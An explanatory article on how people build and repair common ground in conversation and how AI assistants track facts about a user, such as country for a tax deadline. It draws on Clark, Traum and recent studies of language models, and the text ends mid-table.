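# How conversational AI tracks and maintains common ground about a user's situation

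## What is common ground, and how do people build and repair it?

Common ground is the information that people in a conversation believe they share and rely on. Philosophers of language developed the idea in the late 1960s and the 1970s, and psychologists and linguists have since used it to explain how people can say so little and still understand each other. Grounding is how people establish that a listener has understood something well enough for their purpose. (AI researchers also use the word in a different sense, for tying words to physical objects or answers to documents.) Repair is how people notice and fix problems in speaking, hearing or understanding. These ideas matter for AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude because the right answer to many everyday questions depends on facts about the person asking, such as their country, health or job.

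Suppose that Aoife, an illustrator who has just become self-employed, opens a conversation with an assistant by writing that she lives in Dublin. They discuss invoices, bookkeeping software and whether she can claim for a desk. Nine turns after her opening message, she asks when her income tax return is due, and the assistant gives her the United States deadline, 15 April. A self-employed person in Ireland normally files and pays by 31 October, or by a date in mid-November if she does both through the tax authority's online service. The assistant may well have learned the Irish date in training, but it failed to connect her question with her earlier statement that she lives in Dublin. People have elaborate ways of maintaining such connections in conversation.

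### What it takes to share a fact

Most later work on common ground starts from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's account, which *Contributing to Discourse* (Clark and Schaefer, 1989) sets out before criticising. In this account, a speaker takes certain propositions for granted and assumes that the listeners do too. When someone makes an assertion, its content joins these shared presuppositions unless somebody rejects it. For example, once Aoife has written that she lives in Dublin, she can build on that fact without repeating it.

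The background can also grow without anyone asserting anything. If a remark needs a presupposition that is missing, listeners usually supply it, which another philosopher, David Lewis, called accommodation. A newcomer who hears "Even Connie has read *Ulysses*" learns that other people have read the book and that nobody expected Connie to. Similarly, "Your deadline is 15 April" presupposes that the user is an American taxpayer, and if the user doesn't object to the remark, that presupposition goes unchallenged.

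Two people can both believe a fact without it being common ground. Sherlock Holmes may work out from the calluses on a man's thumb that he is a shoemaker, but unless the shoemaker realises that Holmes has done so, neither will treat the man's trade as common ground. This example comes from *Common ground*, a chapter of *Using Language* (1996) by the psychologist Herbert Clark, Schaefer's co-author. The chapter also gives a harder case. A father leaves his son a note to say he will be home at six, but the son never reads it. The son leaves a note with the same message, but the father never gets it. Each now believes that they both believe the father will be home at six. They are right, but neither has good reason for his belief about the other.

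What the father and son lack is a single basis for the belief, one that is open to both. Following Lewis, Clark holds that a fact *p* is common ground in a group when there is some basis *b* such that:

1. everyone in the group is aware of *b*;
2. *b* makes it plain to each of them that all of them are aware of it;
3. *b* makes it plain to each of them that *p*.

For Aoife the basis is her first message. People who can point to a shared basis don't need to go through an endless series of propositions about who knows what (I know it, you know that I know it, I know that you know that I know it). Other writers had defined mutual knowledge as that series, and some then rejected the idea of mutual knowledge because no mind could hold it all. Clark agrees that no mind could. The fourth level alone contains 16 propositions for two people and 81 for three.

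Nobody has direct access to common ground. Each person acts on a private belief about what the two of them share, and these beliefs can differ for a long time before anyone finds out. Clark imagines looking at a shell on a beach with his son. He is convinced that they both take it for a snail shell, while his son is equally convinced that they both take it for a conch. They discover the mismatch only when Clark mentions "the snail shell" and his son asks which one he means.

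### From saying something to sharing it

Stalnaker says little about the moment when an assertion takes effect. Suppose Ann tells Bob "She's leaving", meaning that Connie is leaving her job. Bob may be distracted and hear nothing. He may hear "She's sleeping", think Ann means Diane, or suppose that Connie is leaving her husband. Ann and Bob then have different beliefs about what they share, and every later remark that relies on those beliefs adds to the misunderstanding. Clark and Schaefer complained that most theorists had assumed that what a speaker utters enters common ground automatically, or at least unless the listener objects. They argued that people also look for positive signs of understanding.

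In their model, a remark becomes a contribution in two phases. In the presentation phase, one person, A, presents an utterance for the other, B, to consider. In the acceptance phase, B gives evidence that they understood what A meant, and A registers that evidence. Both are trying to reach the grounding criterion, the mutual belief that B has understood A well enough for current purposes.

Clark and Schaefer took their examples from the London-Lund corpus, a large collection of British conversations that researchers had taped without the speakers' knowledge. In one, a man asks "how much does Norman get off" and the other says "pardon". The first man repeats the question, the other replies "oh, only Friday and Monday", and the first murmurs "m". The first man had said his whole question the first time, but he had not yet succeeded in asking it. By saying "oh", the other man claims to understand,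 and his answer supports the claim because days of the week fit a question about time off. A reply of "about six hundred pounds a month" would have exposed a misunderstanding. Even a fitting answer confirms that the question was understood only once the questioner lets it stand.

The evidence that B can give comes in five main kinds, which Clark and Schaefer ranked roughly from weakest to strongest. Imagine Aoife telling a human accountant, across a desk, that she lives in Dublin:

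- continued attention: the accountant goes on listening and shows no puzzlement;
- a relevant next contribution: the accountant asks whether she has registered with the Irish Revenue;
- acknowledgement: a nod or an "uh huh";
- demonstration: "so you'll be filing in Ireland";
- display: the accountant repeats "Dublin" word for word.

The top of the ranking is open to doubt. The computer scientist David Traum objected that a demonstration is usually better evidence of understanding than a display, because a listener can repeat words without understanding them. For example, an accountant who wrongly took "Dublin" to mean the city in Ohio could repeat the name confidently, but would reveal the mistake by saying "so you'll be filing in Ohio".

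How much evidence people want that they have been understood depends on what is at stake. *Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) reports that callers to British directory enquiries repeated the telephone number back to the operator more than 70% of the time, since a number with one wrong digit is useless. People want less evidence in casual talk. In the London-Lund conversations, questioners explicitly acknowledged an answer, with "m" for example, 41% of the time. They did so 36% of the time face to face and 50% on the telephone, where speakers can't see each other nod.

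If A had to accept B's "m", and that acceptance also needed accepting, and so on, no contribution would ever end. Clark and Schaefer argue that contributions do end because people expect each round of evidence to be weaker than the one before. In one exchange from the corpus, a speaker reads out a library number, "F six two", and the listener repeats it. The speaker says "yes", the listener says "thanks very much", and the two move on. The "yes" is weaker evidence than the repetition, and it needs no acceptance beyond the next move in the conversation.

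### Why the model is hard to build into a machine

Engineers building a system to track grounding could not simply program these two phases. Traum showed why in *Computational Models of Grounding in Collaborative Systems*, using two dialogues about moving freight. In one, a person says "Move the boxcar to Corning", adds "and load it with oranges", and hears "ok". Clark and Schaefer would count both instructions as a single presentation. In the other, the listener says "ok" after each instruction, which makes two presentations. The first utterance is the same in both, so nobody can tell at that moment whether the presentation is over. A scholar can work this out afterwards from the whole transcript, but a system has to decide what to do next while the conversation is still going on.

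Traum and his colleagues replaced the phases with seven acts, each of which a speaker can perform in a single utterance: initiate, continue, acknowledge, repair, request a repair, request an acknowledgement, and cancel. After each utterance, a table of states shows whether an item is grounded, still needs an acknowledgement, or needs a repair first. The scheme ran in a working dialogue system. Traum acknowledges that it treats every item as either grounded or ungrounded, with nothing in between, and that it is not always clear which of the seven acts a real utterance performs. A listener who repeats "to Corning" may be acknowledging the instruction, correcting it, or asking whether they heard it correctly.

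Traum later sketched a formula for what speakers ought to weigh when deciding whether an act of grounding is worth performing. It multiplies the importance of having the item grounded by how much more firmly grounded the act would leave it, then divides by the effort the act takes. If a legal deadline depends on the user's country, grounding the country is important, and saying "since you're in Ireland" takes very little effort. Traum offered no measurements to fit the formula.

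Traum also objects to treating a relevant next contribution as acceptance of the last one, as Clark and Schaefer do. He asks whether the next remark would have been just as relevant if the earlier one had never occurred. "Friday and Monday" makes no sense without the question about Norman, so it is strong evidence that the man heard the question. But a recommendation of bookkeeping software would suit Aoife equally well if she had never mentioned Dublin. By Traum's test, she could receive four helpful replies in a row and still have almost no evidence that the system had registered her country, even though the conversation would seem to her to be going well.

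### Saying less as more is shared

People do not seek all the evidence they could get, because evidence takes work. Clark and Brennan explain how much they seek by the principle of least collaborative effort, which holds that the two parties try to minimize the total work they put into a contribution, from its first word to its acceptance. Under older principles of least effort, the speaker was supposed to produce one brief, perfect utterance. But speakers are short of time and often do not know enough about the listener to manage that. It can be less work for both if the speaker gives a rough description and the listener helps to finish it.

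Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986), in *Referring as a collaborative process*, studied how people build common ground in a controlled experiment. They seated eight pairs of Stanford students with an opaque screen between partners and gave each partner the same 12 cards. Each card showed a Tangram figure, an abstract silhouette that might resemble a dancer, a kneeling man, or nothing in particular. One partner, the director, had the cards in a set order and had to get the other, the matcher, to arrange the second set the same way. They could talk as much as they liked. Each pair did this six times, with a new order each time, in about 25 minutes.

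Directors used an average of 41 words per figure in the first round and 8 in the sixth. Their speaking turns fell from 3.7 per figure to about one. One director first described a figure as "a person who's ice skating, except they're sticking two arms out in front" and by the end called it "the ice skater". Accuracy stayed high, with an error rate of 2% over the whole experiment.

Having fewer cards left to confuse explains only part of the drop. It shortens descriptions within a round, where the last card hardly needs describing. But the same number of cards runs out in every round, so if this were the whole explanation, the saving from one position to the next would stay constant across rounds. It shrank from 4.6 words per position in the first round to 0.4 in the sixth. By then the pairs were relying on descriptions that both had accepted earlier, and the number of remaining cards scarcely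 mattered. Robert Krauss and Sidney Weinheimer had found in 1964 that speakers shortened their descriptions in this way only if the listener could talk back, which also suggests that the partner plays a part in the process.

The pattern has held up beyond this small sample of eight pairs of students. In *Coordinating Beliefs in Conversation* (1992), Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark quote a pair who shortened their description of a figure from 54 words to four, and list several other experiments with the same result. In *Characterizing Language Use in a Collaborative Situated Game* (2025), Tomlin, Zhou and colleagues recorded 18 pairs of strangers playing the cooperative puzzle game *Portal 2* and found that the players settled on their own names for unfamiliar objects.

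"The ice skater" is useless to anyone who missed the earlier rounds. Aoife's question has the same weakness. She asks when her return is due and leaves out "Irish" because she has every reason to think the country is settled. That is sensible if both partners remember her first message, but if her partner has lost track of it, the question lacks the one word that would have produced the right date.

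### What people presume about strangers, and what they learn together

Some common ground comes from outside the conversation. Clark distinguishes two kinds. Communal common ground is what people presume they share because they belong to the same community, such as New Zealanders, eye doctors or baseball fans. Personal common ground is what they share from having seen, said or done things together, so strangers have only the communal kind.

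People can infer what kinds of things someone knows from the communities they belong to, even without belonging to those communities themselves. Clark does not know the name of New Zealand's prime minister, but once he learns that Ann is a New Zealander, he can take it as common ground that she does. He calls this outside information, which means knowing the types of things insiders know without knowing the particulars. Similarly, somebody in Boston who hears that Aoife lives in Dublin can realise that Irish tax rules apply and that the deadline for returns needs looking up, even without knowing the date. Her remark is personal common ground, established in this one conversation, and it lets the listener infer a great deal of communal common ground.

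Ellen Isaacs and Clark tested how quickly people work out each other's background in an experiment published in 1987, which Clark describes in the same chapter. In each of 32 pairs, a director told a matcher how to put 16 postcards of New York landmarks in a particular order. In some pairs both people were New Yorkers, in some only one was, and in some neither was. Nobody told them in advance who knew the city.

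When pairs of people matched postcards of New York, their descriptions and questions quickly showed how well each knew the city. One director called a card "Citicorp Center", naming the building itself, while the matcher asked about the photograph, wanting to know whether the view was from the base. From that exchange, both could tell who knew New York, and neither had to mention a home town or ask about one. After two postcards, people could distinguish New Yorkers from outsiders 85% of the time by what they said, without help from accent. However, local knowledge showed in nearly every sentence of this task. A request for help with an invoice reveals much less about where the writer lives, though a currency sign or a spelling may offer a clue.

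People also act on such judgments. In another study that Clark recounts, a Harvard student stopped pedestrians in Boston and asked the way to Jordan Marsh, a nearby department store. When he spoke with a local accent, he got short, practical directions. When he added that he was from out of town, the directions were longer and named more landmarks. A rural Missouri accent had the same effect, even when he didn't say he was from out of town. Clark and Murphy (1982), in *Audience design in meaning and reference*, call this audience design, which means shaping an utterance for particular listeners and what they know. A quick, reasonable guess based on community membership can still be wrong about the person. Clark has often heard people with non-local accents complain that locals give them directions as if they had just arrived, however long they have lived in a place.

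People's guesses about what others know also tend to be biased towards what they know themselves. Susan Fussell and Krauss showed Columbia University students pictures of 15 public figures and asked how recognisable each would be to other students there. Their ratings correlated at 0.95 with how many students could name each face, which ranged from 93% for Woody Allen to almost none for some financiers. But about half of the students could name General Alexander Haig, and they thought him far more recognisable than the others did. Psychologists call this the false consensus effect, and according to Clark, it occurs in judgments of factual knowledge, political opinions and personal problems.

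The students were rating photographs, so the result concerns what people believe about others' knowledge. It doesn't show how far they would have talked past a real listener, who can frown or say "who?". Still, it suggests that in audience design, speakers start from what they know themselves and often adjust too little for their partner, so they rely heavily on the partner's feedback.

### How people repair a misunderstanding

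Repair usually happens in one of three places. The speaker may break off mid-utterance and start again, as the man asking about Norman did after a false start with "is it". The listener may ask for a repair in the next turn, with "pardon" or "who?", which is known as other-initiated repair. Or the listener's reply may reveal a misunderstanding, which the speaker then corrects in the third turn. Clark and Schaefer quote a man who asks who "evaluates" a property, is told that it is the building society's surveyor, and replies, "no, I meant who decides what price it'll go on the market".

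The sociologists Emanuel Schegloff, Gail Jefferson and Harvey Sacks found in 1977 that speakers prefer to repair their own utterances before anyone prompts them. The principle of least collaborative effort can explain this preference, since an unprompted repair fits within the speaker's current turn, whereas a listener's prompt adds at least one turn and an answer to it.

When listeners do prompt the speaker for a repair, they tend to show how much they heard or understood. They may not have noticed that the speaker said anything, may have noticed but not made out the words, or may have heard the words but not known what the speaker meant. A listener who says "Pardon" is asking for the whole utterance again. A narrower prompt is easier to answer. One speaker in the London-Lund corpus asks what to do "about uh this boy then", the listener says "Duveen?", and the speaker confirms with "m" before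 the listener answers the question. "Dublin in Ireland?" would be another narrow prompt.

In the first round of the Tangram experiment, Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs counted at least one request for a fuller description on 36% of card placements. Over the next five rounds, the rate was 12, 8, 3, 1 and 3%. Directors corrected themselves 85 times across the 96 placements in the first round, and six times in the last. So people need the most clarification at the start, when they share the least. The exact figures are specific to this task, in which strangers described odd shapes to one another, and do not carry over to a chat about invoices, for example. Comparable material from ordinary conversation is hard to find, since Tomlin and colleagues report that clarification and repair seldom appear in most existing collections of dialogue.

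Third-turn repair depends on the person who asked noticing a misunderstanding in the reply, which Aoife may not be able to do. The man who asked about the property knew what he had meant, so he could see that the reply had missed it. Aoife asked about the deadline because she did not know it, so 15 April looks to her like a good answer. She has no reason to object unless something else in the reply reveals the misunderstanding, such as a mention of the Internal Revenue Service. People ask assistants about things they cannot check themselves, and this last opportunity for repair is least likely to work in those cases.

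### What typing changes

Most of this research concerns speech. Clark and Brennan asked what happens to grounding in other media, and reasoned that people will use whichever techniques cost the pair least in the medium they have. They described eleven costs. These are the ones that shift most when people type:

| Cost | Talking face to face | Typing |
|---|---|---|
| Producing words | Low | Higher, so people use fewer words |
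| Acknowledging | A well-timed "okay" interrupts nobody | Hard to time, and may interrupt the other typist |
| Changing speakers | Low | Higher, so people try to do more in each turn |
| Delay | High, because a silence carries meaning | None in e-mail, where nobody notices a pause |
| Making a mistake | Listeners expect some | Harder to excuse in e-mail, where the writer could have revised |
| Repair by the other person | Moderate | Very high when replies do not come at once |

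A chat with an AI assistant falls somewhere between the e-mail and the keyboard links that Clark and Brennan wrote about in 1991. Replies come within seconds, as on a keyboard link, while the user can revise a message before sending it and reread the whole exchange, as in e-mail. The chat lacks the small, almost effortless signals of speech, such as a nod when Aoife mentions Dublin. Only experiments can settle whether chatbots make up for that in words. However, Aoife's message is still on the screen nine turns later, which gives her a better basis for believing that the fact is shared than a spoken remark would.

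Traum reports that in a set of spoken problem-solving dialogues, more than 93% of substantive turns drew some grounding response from the partner. When people solved a mystery together in a text-based virtual world with a shared whiteboard, only 41% of communications did. The tasks differed as well as the media, so the gap can't be attributed to typing alone. Traum suggests that the effort of grounding matters. He also suggests that people treat what is on a persistent whiteboard as shared without anyone having to say so, which is safe only if both people are actually looking at the board.

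### Terms for language models

An AI assistant runs on a language model, which developers usually train in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word or word fragment across a vast body of text. The resulting base model can only continue the text it is given. Instruction tuning then trains it on examples of requests and good responses, often along with ratings of its own answers, to produce the instruction-tuned model that people chat with. The context window is the text available to the model when it produces a reply, and it has a maximum length. It often begins with a system prompt, which the provider or developer places before the conversation and the user usually does not see.

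## Where does a chatbot keep what it knows about a user, and does that count as common ground?

When Aoife asks about her tax return, the model can use the fact that she lives in Dublin only if the context window contains that fact or a clue to it. Her first message puts it there. The company running the assistant can add more facts through the system prompt, persistent memory (notes about her from earlier chats) and the results of tools such as web search. The model receives all of this as text.

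### How a fact about the user reaches a reply

A direct statement is the most reliable source, and Aoife can point to it because it stays on her screen. She also gives clues unintentionally. If she writes "cheque" and prices her drawings in euros, she is probably in Ireland, since few other countries combine British spelling with the euro. But such guesses can be wrong, because people write in second languages and invoice clients abroad. *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), Anthropic's published instructions for its model, prohibits Claude from using a name it has inferred from an email address or username, because Claude cannot verify who someone is.

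The date often comes from the system prompt, since a model has no clock. The 9 November version of Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) has a slot for the current date and time but none for the user's country. Claude Opus 5's reliable knowledge ends in May 2026, and its instructions are to answer as a well-informed person from that month would if talking to someone today. From the prompt alone, Claude could work out which 31 October comes next, but not whether that is Aoife's deadline. Its instructions also favour addressing an ambiguous question before asking for clarification, so it may guess a country before asking.

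Published prompts are only part of what a model receives. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the company publishes only the version used for some chats with web search off. Developers who build their own products on Claude don't get this prompt, so their assistants may lack even the date unless the developers add it. The software developer Simon Willison points out that the published prompts also omit the descriptions of Claude's tools. When he asked Claude Opus 4.7 to list its tools, it included ones for searching past conversations and finding places.

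Duck.ai, a chat service run by the search company DuckDuckGo, passes users' messages to other companies' models. It also sends the date, the user's time zone and a preferred system of units, which it guesses from the region of the user's internet address. It sends a city-level location only if the user turns that on. These details could help Aoife if the model combined them. Greenwich Mean Time fits Dublin, London and Lisbon, and metric units make the United States unlikely, so 15 April should look doubtful even if she had never named a country. Many computers label time zones by city, and "Europe/Dublin" would make Ireland almost certain.

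A company can know roughly where a user is without passing that on to the model. According to Anthropic's *Does Claude use my location?*, as of November 2025, the company always infers a rough location from a person's internet address to enforce its terms and prevent abuse. Claude may also use the city or region inferred from that address for features such as local web search, though users can switch off that second use. In April 2026, Anthropic's *System Prompts* (2026) instructed Claude Opus 4.7 to try looking up a person's location with a tool before asking for it. Google can tailor AI responses in its search services to an area where someone has searched in the past, which works less well for a person who has just moved.

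Persistent memory carries facts from one chat to the next. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* explains that Claude saves notes by topic during a chat, and that consumers have this feature on by default. Some business customers still have an older version, which updates a summary every 24 hours. If Aoife mentions Dublin in March, Claude may still have a note of it in October, which she can read and edit in her settings. Deleting a chat does not delete the notes that came from it. Each project, a separate workspace within Claude, has its own memory, so a fact she gives in one may be missing elsewhere. By default, Claude saves nothing about her health, and it never saves her immigration status, even if she asks, although either can change which answer is right.

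OpenAI says ChatGPT may personalise replies using past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files and connected email. Users can review these sources, but the company warns that the list may not show every factor behind a reply.

Clark's definition of common ground requires a basis that both parties are aware of, but some of these sources are much easier for the user to see than others. Aoife can see her own message, and she can see a saved note if she opens her settings, but she usually can't see a time zone in a system prompt. If an assistant relied on the time zone without telling her, it might give her the right date, but she wouldn't know it had guessed her country.

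### Rereading instead of remembering

Once a fact is in the context window, the model does not file it away. The philosophers Rachel Sterken and James Kirkpatrick describe the procedure: Sterken and Kirkpatrick, in *Conversational Alignment With Artificial Intelligence in Context* (2025), explain that at each turn a language model takes as input the new message together with all the previous messages and replies that fit. When Aoife asks about her return, the model processes her first message again, along with everything about invoices, software and the desk. At the next turn it does so again, with one more exchange added. (Engineers store intermediate results to save computing, but this doesn't change what the model has to go on.)

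This procedure doesn't mark "I live in Dublin" as settled. Sterken and Kirkpatrick write that language models keep no structured model of the conversation, only one long string of text. Traum's dialogue system did keep a structured model, in its table of states. Persistent memory is a kind of separate record, but a note that Aoife lives in Dublin may not show whether she said so or the assistant inferred it. Some assistants also write themselves notes during long tasks, which return to the model's input as more text.

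Engineers can add a fuller record, such as the dialogue graph that Jokinen and Traum (2026) present in *Computational Models of Conversational Grounding*, lectures for a European summer school in August 2026. After each turn, a language model extracts the statements in it and the people, places and things they mention, and the system stores these as linked points with the time of the turn. The system can label each point as explicitly grounded, implicitly grounded or ungrounded. If Aoife confirmed that she lived in Dublin, the system would label that statement explicitly grounded. It would treat linked items as grounded too, unless contrary evidence appeared. Later answers could then draw on the label instead of depending on whether the model gave enough weight to a sentence from nine turns earlier. But the extraction can go wrong. In one set of tests that Jokinen and Traum report, models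 asked to build such records left out some items and invented others.

When a conversation outgrows the context window, the system has to drop or condense the oldest text. A summary might mention the bookkeeping software but omit Dublin. But ten turns about invoices are far below the limit of a current model, so a lack of room can't explain the wrong date in Aoife's chat.

### What the model's internal activity reveals

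As the model processes text, it can form something like an estimate of who is writing. Researchers look for such estimates with probes, simple classifiers trained to identify a property from the model's internal activity. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024), Yida Chen and colleagues studied the 13-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023. They generated conversations with users of a known age, gender, education or socioeconomic status, and found that probes could recover these attributes. A probe can recover an attribute that the model doesn't use, so they also altered the activity along the directions the probes had found. The model's answers changed to suit a different kind of user.

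In *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025), Vera Neplenbroek and colleagues tested what happens when hints about a user conflict with what the user says. They wrote artificial conversations containing stereotypical hints about a user's demographic group. The models inferred the group from the hints, and for some groups the inference persisted after the user stated a different identity. The researchers reduced the problem by using a probe to push the models' internal activity towards the stated identity. If country works in the same way, an assistant could read "Dublin" and still answer as if the user were in the United States. But both teams studied broad demographic categories in artificial conversations, and neither result shows that this happens with a tax deadline.

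Such an internal estimate resembles Sherlock Holmes's private deduction about the shoemaker. Even if the estimate is right, the user cannot tell that the model has made it, and so cannot rely on it or correct it.

### Four ways to get the user's situation wrong

Errors about a user's situation fall into four types, which depend on what the available text contains:

- An unfounded default: Aoife has given no sign of where she lives, and the assistant supplies the American deadline as if she had.
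- Drift: she has said that she lives in Dublin, which is still true, and nine turns later the assistant gives her the American deadline.
- Reliance on a stale fact: she has moved to Lisbon for good, but a saved note still places her in Dublin, and the assistant gives her the Irish deadline for a year in which she no longer lived there.
- False common ground: the assistant suggested that she set up a limited company, she asked what it would cost and changed the subject, and it later explains which return "your company" must file.

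The same wrong answer can come from different failures. "15 April" is an unfounded default in one chat and drift in another, and only the earlier messages show which. These failures also need different remedies. Asking Aoife for her country would prevent the unfounded default, but in the drift case she has already given it. Checking her saved note against the original chat would not expose the problem, because the note was correct when the assistant wrote it. In the company example, the assistant has the correct text available but mistook a suggestion for a decision.

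Jokinen and Traum mention a real case similar to drift, from a 2023 comparison of ChatGPT with databases of linked facts. When asked for restaurants on the Tokyo waterfront, ChatGPT listed restaurants in San Francisco. The location was in the request itself, so the model did not have to connect it with an earlier turn.

### Can a person and a model share common ground?

Jokinen and Traum asked their students whether language models can manage grounding, and offered two opposing answers, that they do not manage it at all or that they can with help from structures such as the dialogue graph. Philosophers face a further difficulty because the usual definitions of common ground refer to what people believe and are aware of, and it is unclear whether a language model believes anything.

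Sterken and Kirkpatrick approach the matter by asking what a system would have to do to converse as people do. Their framework, CONTEXT-ALIGN, has eleven requirements. The system should:

1. interpret words such as "here", "now" and "tall" according to who is speaking, where, when and for what purpose;
2. update what the parties share as the conversation goes on, and keep the common ground of different conversations separate;
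3. keep track of the moves each party has made and what they now permit, and repair this record when communication breaks down;
4. follow the topic and the question under discussion;
5. absorb corrections without making the user repeat earlier information;
6. understand and produce implied meanings, requests, promises and other non-literal uses of language;
7. follow ethical principles without a disproportionate cost to communication;
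8. notice when different audiences or settings have become mixed up, and infer or ask which one applies;
9. point out misunderstandings and ask the user to resolve ambiguities;
10. let users ask how it understands the current context, so that they can correct it;
11. carry information over from earlier conversations, within the limits of privacy.

Several of these requirements apply to Aoife's chat. If the chatbot had met the second, it would have kept using Dublin, and meeting the tenth would have let her find out that it had stopped. According to the paper, every requirement assumes that the chatbot can identify and reason about users' mental states.

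Sterken and Kirkpatrick argue that current designs make the list hard to satisfy. A system that retains too little loses track of the conversation, while one that retains too much may mix up separate matters, as when a customer asks about a software bug, then about a bill, and receives troubleshooting steps for the bill. They call this mixing context collapse, a term from research on social media, where a single post reaches friends, relatives and employers at once. They also object that users have to describe the context for the model in advance, as a theatre director sets a stage, whereas people build it together and adjust as they go. They add that training and system prompts give the model a fixed manner that users can't renegotiate during the conversation. They lean towards thinking these limits are insurmountable in principle, but allow that they might not be.

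The evidence for such a strong conclusion is thin. Their examples mostly illustrate what could go wrong, without measuring how often it does, and the models they describe are of the generation of GPT-4 and Claude 3. Some of their claims are now out of date. They say that a user cannot get a model to adopt a sarcastic tone without circumventing its safeguards, but current assistants will readily do so on request. Products now carry notes between chats, which partly meets the eleventh requirement, and Claude's separate project memories help with the second. People also face the trade-off behind the dilemma about memory, and it doesn't show that no design could manage it. Their more modest point about the missing record is more convincing. A transcript lets the model see what Aoife said, but doesn't indicate that she and the assistant have settled it.

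Another definition of common ground avoids the question of minds. It builds on the role of acceptance in Stalnaker's account, in which people can accept a claim for the purposes of a conversation without believing it. Stalnaker still relied on what the parties believe about one another, but in 1970 the philosopher Charles Hamblin proposed a more public version. Each participant in his dialogues has a "commitment store", a record of the statements they have made or conceded, whatever they privately think. On this view, Aoife and the assistant share the fact that she lives in Dublin if she has said so, the assistant has responded in a way that counts as accepting it, and both must then treat it as true until one of them withdraws it. The assistant violates that commitment by giving her the American deadline, whether or not the model believes anything.

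Traum's recent work shows how an observer could apply such a definition. His lectures with Jokinen replace his earlier two-way division with a scale of degrees of grounding, most of which depend on what the parties visibly do. An item that draws no response is "unacknowledged". An "okay" moves it to "agreed-signal", and repeating the content back moves it to "agreed-content". Anyone with a transcript could place Dublin on this scale. Claude might not often reach the upper end, because its November 2026 instructions discourage quoting or paraphrasing users' messages unless they ask, on the grounds that it can seem rude.

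Researchers were applying the idea of grounding to computers long before chatbots raised questions about machine belief. *The Grounding Problem in Conversations With and Through Computers* (Brennan, 1998) describes a man called Don who types a command to copy a report into a public directory. The computer responds with only a new prompt, so he copies a budget the same way. He later discovers that the directory never existed. The computer had saved the report as a file called "public" and then overwritten it with the budget. Brennan explains such errors, without assuming that the operating system has a mind, as failures of grounding in which the user and the system lack enough evidence to coordinate what each of them knows. The extra work of checking often falls to the user.

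One weakness of defining common ground by acceptance is that an assistant can easily signal that it accepts a fact and later ignore it. It can write "since you're in Dublin" in its second reply and give the American date in its tenth. If the phrase is enough for acceptance, common ground does little to protect Aoife from such errors. If acceptance also requires the assistant to act on the fact from then on, no single reply can establish it, and she has to keep checking. Researchers can still test whether later replies are consistent with a stated fact without deciding what the model believes. Such tests are enough to judge how well an assistant tracks her situation, though they don't settle whether the model understands her.

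### What users assume a chatbot shares with them

Common ground involves both parties, and users bring their own assumptions to a chat. *Seeking common ground with a conversational chatbot* (Dombi, Sydorenko and Timpe-Laughlin, 2025) analysed 96 typed conversations in English between 32 Hungarian university students and BlenderBot, an older chatbot from Meta. Each student talked to it on three consecutive days and was told to introduce themselves and get to know it.

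Many students treated the chatbot as if it shared their general knowledge and culture, which is communal common ground. They asked about television series and pancake recipes, and some used idioms or irony. One asked, "Cat got your tongue?", and BlenderBot replied that it was mad at its cat. Another wished it "May the force be with you" and got a reply that missed the reference to *Star Wars*. Dombi and colleagues think some students were testing the chatbot's limits, so it's hard to say how many expected it to understand them.

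Some students also assumed personal common ground. On the second day, 9 of the 32 opened by referring to their earlier conversation, and 8 did so on the third. One asked, "Hi again, how's nursing school?", because BlenderBot had claimed to be studying nursing. Some also expected BlenderBot to be consistent within a chat. It told one student that it disliked snakes, then that it loved them and kept several, then that it was not a fan. The student reminded it of its earlier statements, but this didn't help, and the student left without saying goodbye.

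Conversations also grew longer after the first day, from an average of 344 words to 439 on each of the next two days. The researchers take this as a sign that people were learning how to talk to the system. Greater comfort with the task could also explain it, and the study had no comparison group talking to a person. The researchers inferred the students' assumptions from the transcripts without asking the students about them, so "Hi Blender, remember me?" could express an expectation of being remembered or be a real question.

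A user who asks an assistant that question today is more likely to get a truthful yes, but the answer depends on settings and on where the earlier chat took place. Claude's memory, for instance, leaves out incognito chats. If Aoife mentioned Dublin in one, she may remember telling Claude where she lives, but Claude's memory won't include it.

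## Do chatbots check what they share with the user, or presume it?

An assistant that is unsure where Aoife pays tax can ask her before giving a deadline, or it can state its assumption, as in "since you're in Ireland, it's 31 October", so that she can correct it. Studies published between 2023 and November 2026 have found that language models seldom ask clarifying questions, even when a request omits information they need. They often signal that they have understood, but those signals poorly predict whether a later answer will take account of what the user said.

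### Fewer questions than a human expert

Much of this research builds on an experiment by Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*. They took 300 typed conversations in which one person, the expert, was supporting someone in distress, teaching English, or persuading someone to give to charity. At each of the expert's turns, they gave GPT-3.5 the conversation so far and had it write the next message. They compared its messages with the expert's by counting three acts: clarifying what the other person meant, asking a follow-up question, and sending a message that only acknowledged the last one.

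GPT-3.5's messages were on average 77.5% less likely to contain one of these acts. In the emotional-support chats, human supporters asked a follow-up question in 28% of their messages, and the model in 11%. The supporters asked for clarification in 3%, and the model never did.

People do not often ask for clarification either. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) cites Matthew Purver's count of 418 clarification requests in 11,800 turns of British conversation, or about 3.5%. Whether a model asks at the right moments therefore matters more than how often it asks. Shaikh and Gligorić's team measured this with Cohen's kappa, on which 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In the support chats, people's agreement with one another about where these acts belonged was just under 0.4. GPT-3.5's agreement with the human supporter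 was 0.12 for follow-up questions, 0.03 for acknowledgements and zero for clarifications.

### What happens in real chats

Those messages were simulated, and supporting a distressed stranger calls for more questions than most tasks do. Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, turned to records of real use. One set of logs came from WildChat, a project that gave people free access to OpenAI's models in return for their conversations, and another came from Microsoft's Bing Chat. For comparison, they used MultiWOZ, a collection of dialogues in which a person plays the assistant and helps with tasks such as booking a hotel. They sorted messages into eight acts, in three groups that they called advancing, disambiguating and addressing:

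| Group | Act | Example from a chat about tax |
|---|---|---|
| Advancing the conversation | Next turn | The assistant answers the question |
| Advancing the conversation | Acknowledgement | "I see, you're self-employed" |
| Advancing the conversation | Follow-up | "Can you add the deadline for paying?" |
| Disambiguating | Clarification | "Do you mean income tax or VAT?" |
| Disambiguating | Over-response | The assistant gives the deadline, then explains several other taxes |
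| Addressing a failure | Repair | "No, I meant in Ireland" |
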